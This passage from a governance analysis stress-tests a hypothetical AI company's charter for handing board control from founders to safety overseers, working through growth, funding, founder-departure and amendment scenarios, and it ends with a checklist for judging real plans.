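| All five founders leave in month 11 | Nothing until the backstop in month 18 | Nobody at first, then probably the absent founders |
| Attempt to amend the charter in month 27 | The backstop in month 30 | Nobody until month 30, then the overseers |

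**Rapid growth.** The overseers gain their majority in month 21, the right month according to the model. But Alder reaches the warning level nine months earlier, and by month 21 its best model can handle tasks that take a person 128 working days. The overseers can veto releases from month 12, but this veto doesn't cover models that Alder uses only internally. Alder could therefore use an unreleased model to build the next one during those nine months. The second-stage veto should also cover internal use above a certain capability level.

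If task length doubled still faster, every six weeks, the schedule would transfer control too late. Alder would reach the final warning level in month 6 and the overseers would take over in month 15, but control should have moved in month 11. Choosing the four directors in advance and cutting the last wait from six months to two would remove the delay.

**Slow growth.** Harm doubles only every two years, so keeping the founders in control would have been worthwhile until about month 52. The backstop removes them 22 months too soon. The benefit lost over those 22 months, minus the harm avoided, is about 6.5 units, equivalent to five months of founder control at its initial value.

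This is a real loss, and investors will complain about it. But if growth had been rapid and the capability test had failed, the overseers would have taken over in month 30 instead of month 21, and the delay would have led to a loss of about 7.2 units. On these assumptions, a transfer nine months late under rapid growth is worse than one 22 months early under slow growth. Alder could also allow a single one-year extension, which would still transfer control before month 52.

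**A cash crisis.** Alder has raised $4.5 billion by month 20 and can't pay its computing bill. An investor offers $6 billion, which takes the total past $10 billion. The auditor certifies the new total in month 21, and the overseers are due to take over six months later. The investment has brought the transfer forward by three months, so the investor has a good reason to ask for something in return.

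The charter protects the overseers' seats but doesn't restrict who may receive the founders' seats. If the founders give the investor two of their three seats, investors will hold four of the seven seats until month 27. Lenders gained a board majority at MPower through a similar bargain. The charter should prevent this by requiring that any seat the founders give up go to an independent director chosen by a neutral body.

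Suppliers can apply pressure without holding any seats. Their contracts with Anthropic, as Zinner describes them, determine when it can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. There is no sign that a supplier has used these rights to influence the company. Anthropic is also not short of cash. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sale, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the year after 30 September. Alder would be in a much weaker position to resist such pressure.

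Loan agreements often let the lender demand immediate repayment if control of the borrower changes. If Alder signs one of these, the final stage could cause a second cash crisis. Every large lender and supplier should therefore agree in writing that the scheduled transfer doesn't count as a change of control.

**Sudden loss of the founders.** All five founders leave for a rival in month 11. The schedule's worst fault is that it has no departure trigger. Four seats are empty, and Delaware's default rules require four directors for a valid meeting of a seven-seat board, so the remaining three can't act. The founders still own the stock that elects the four missing directors, so they could fill the seats with allies and control Alder while working for a competitor.

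In the crossing-point model, the founder benefit falls to zero on the day the founders leave, so the only reason to wait is that the overseers aren't ready. Alder should add a rule that applies when fewer than two founders still work there full time. The second stage would then begin at once, neutral directors would temporarily fill the founders' three remaining seats, and the overseers would gain their majority six months later, in month 17.

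Anthropic's rules cover part of this problem. Its founders' company can remove a member who has quit, died or sold too many shares, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. But the count of remaining founders includes co-founders "or their successors", so a founder who can name a successor could leave without bringing the end of the special voting power any closer.

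**A late attempt to amend the charter.** In month 27, founders and investors try to move the final backstop from month 30 to month 54. They have the support of five directors but need six, and they have 80% of the general vote but need 85%. The overseers' class also votes against them. Even if they had won all three votes, the required year's notice would have delayed the change past month 30.

Founders who had read the charter carefully would have proposed the amendment in month 17. The notice period would then have ended just before month 30, when the overseers still had only one director. The other six directors could have approved the amendment, and only the employees and the class veto could still have blocked it. The period just before the second stage is therefore more dangerous than the period just before the third.

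They could also try to weaken the overseers through a change that doesn't appear to affect their stock. For example, if the charter promised the overseers "four seats" rather than "a majority", enlarging the board to eleven would leave them with a minority. The class vote that Delaware law provides may not cover such a change. When Fox proposed to shield its officers from some lawsuits, holders of its non-voting stock wanted a separate vote, but a Delaware court held that the right to sue was not a special right of their class. Alder's charter should therefore list what the overseers can veto, including changes to the size of the board and to the definitions of the triggers.

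Founders and investors could also try to move Alder to another state by a simple majority vote, as The Trade Desk proposed to do. They have 80% of the votes, so they would succeed unless the overseers' veto extended to the move.

### A checklist for a real plan

Someone judging a real plan can start with these questions. The second matters most, because a plan that doesn't answer it may never transfer control.

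1. **Can outsiders read every document that matters?** The pre-listing charter at Anthropic relied on an unpublished voting agreement for its definition of "Founders". loops thought that this agreement might also restrict whom the trust could appoint as directors.
2. **On what date does each step happen if every test fails and every founder objects?** "When the board considers it appropriate" is not a date.
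3. **Do the overseers get a majority, or a fixed number of seats?** A fixed number needs protection against a larger board.
4. **How many months pass between a trigger and the new directors' first meeting?** Count certification, recruitment and any waiting period, and compare the total with how fast the developer's models are improving.
5. **Who makes the final decision to release a model or use it internally?** At OpenAI, an internal group gives advice, but Sam Altman or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough, according to Stokel-Walker. The foundation's committee has to step in if it disagrees.
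6. **Which groups could amend the plan together?** Use all outstanding votes, then repeat the calculation for the next large funding round.
7. **What share of the company can change hands before the overseers hear about it?** The charter described in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* required notice for transfers of at least 50% of the voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred 2%, though he was unsure what that would cost the company.
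8. **Who fills the founders' seats if they all leave tomorrow?** The answer should not be the founders.
9. **Could a lender or supplier demand money because control has moved?** If so, the company needs a waiver before the first stage begins.
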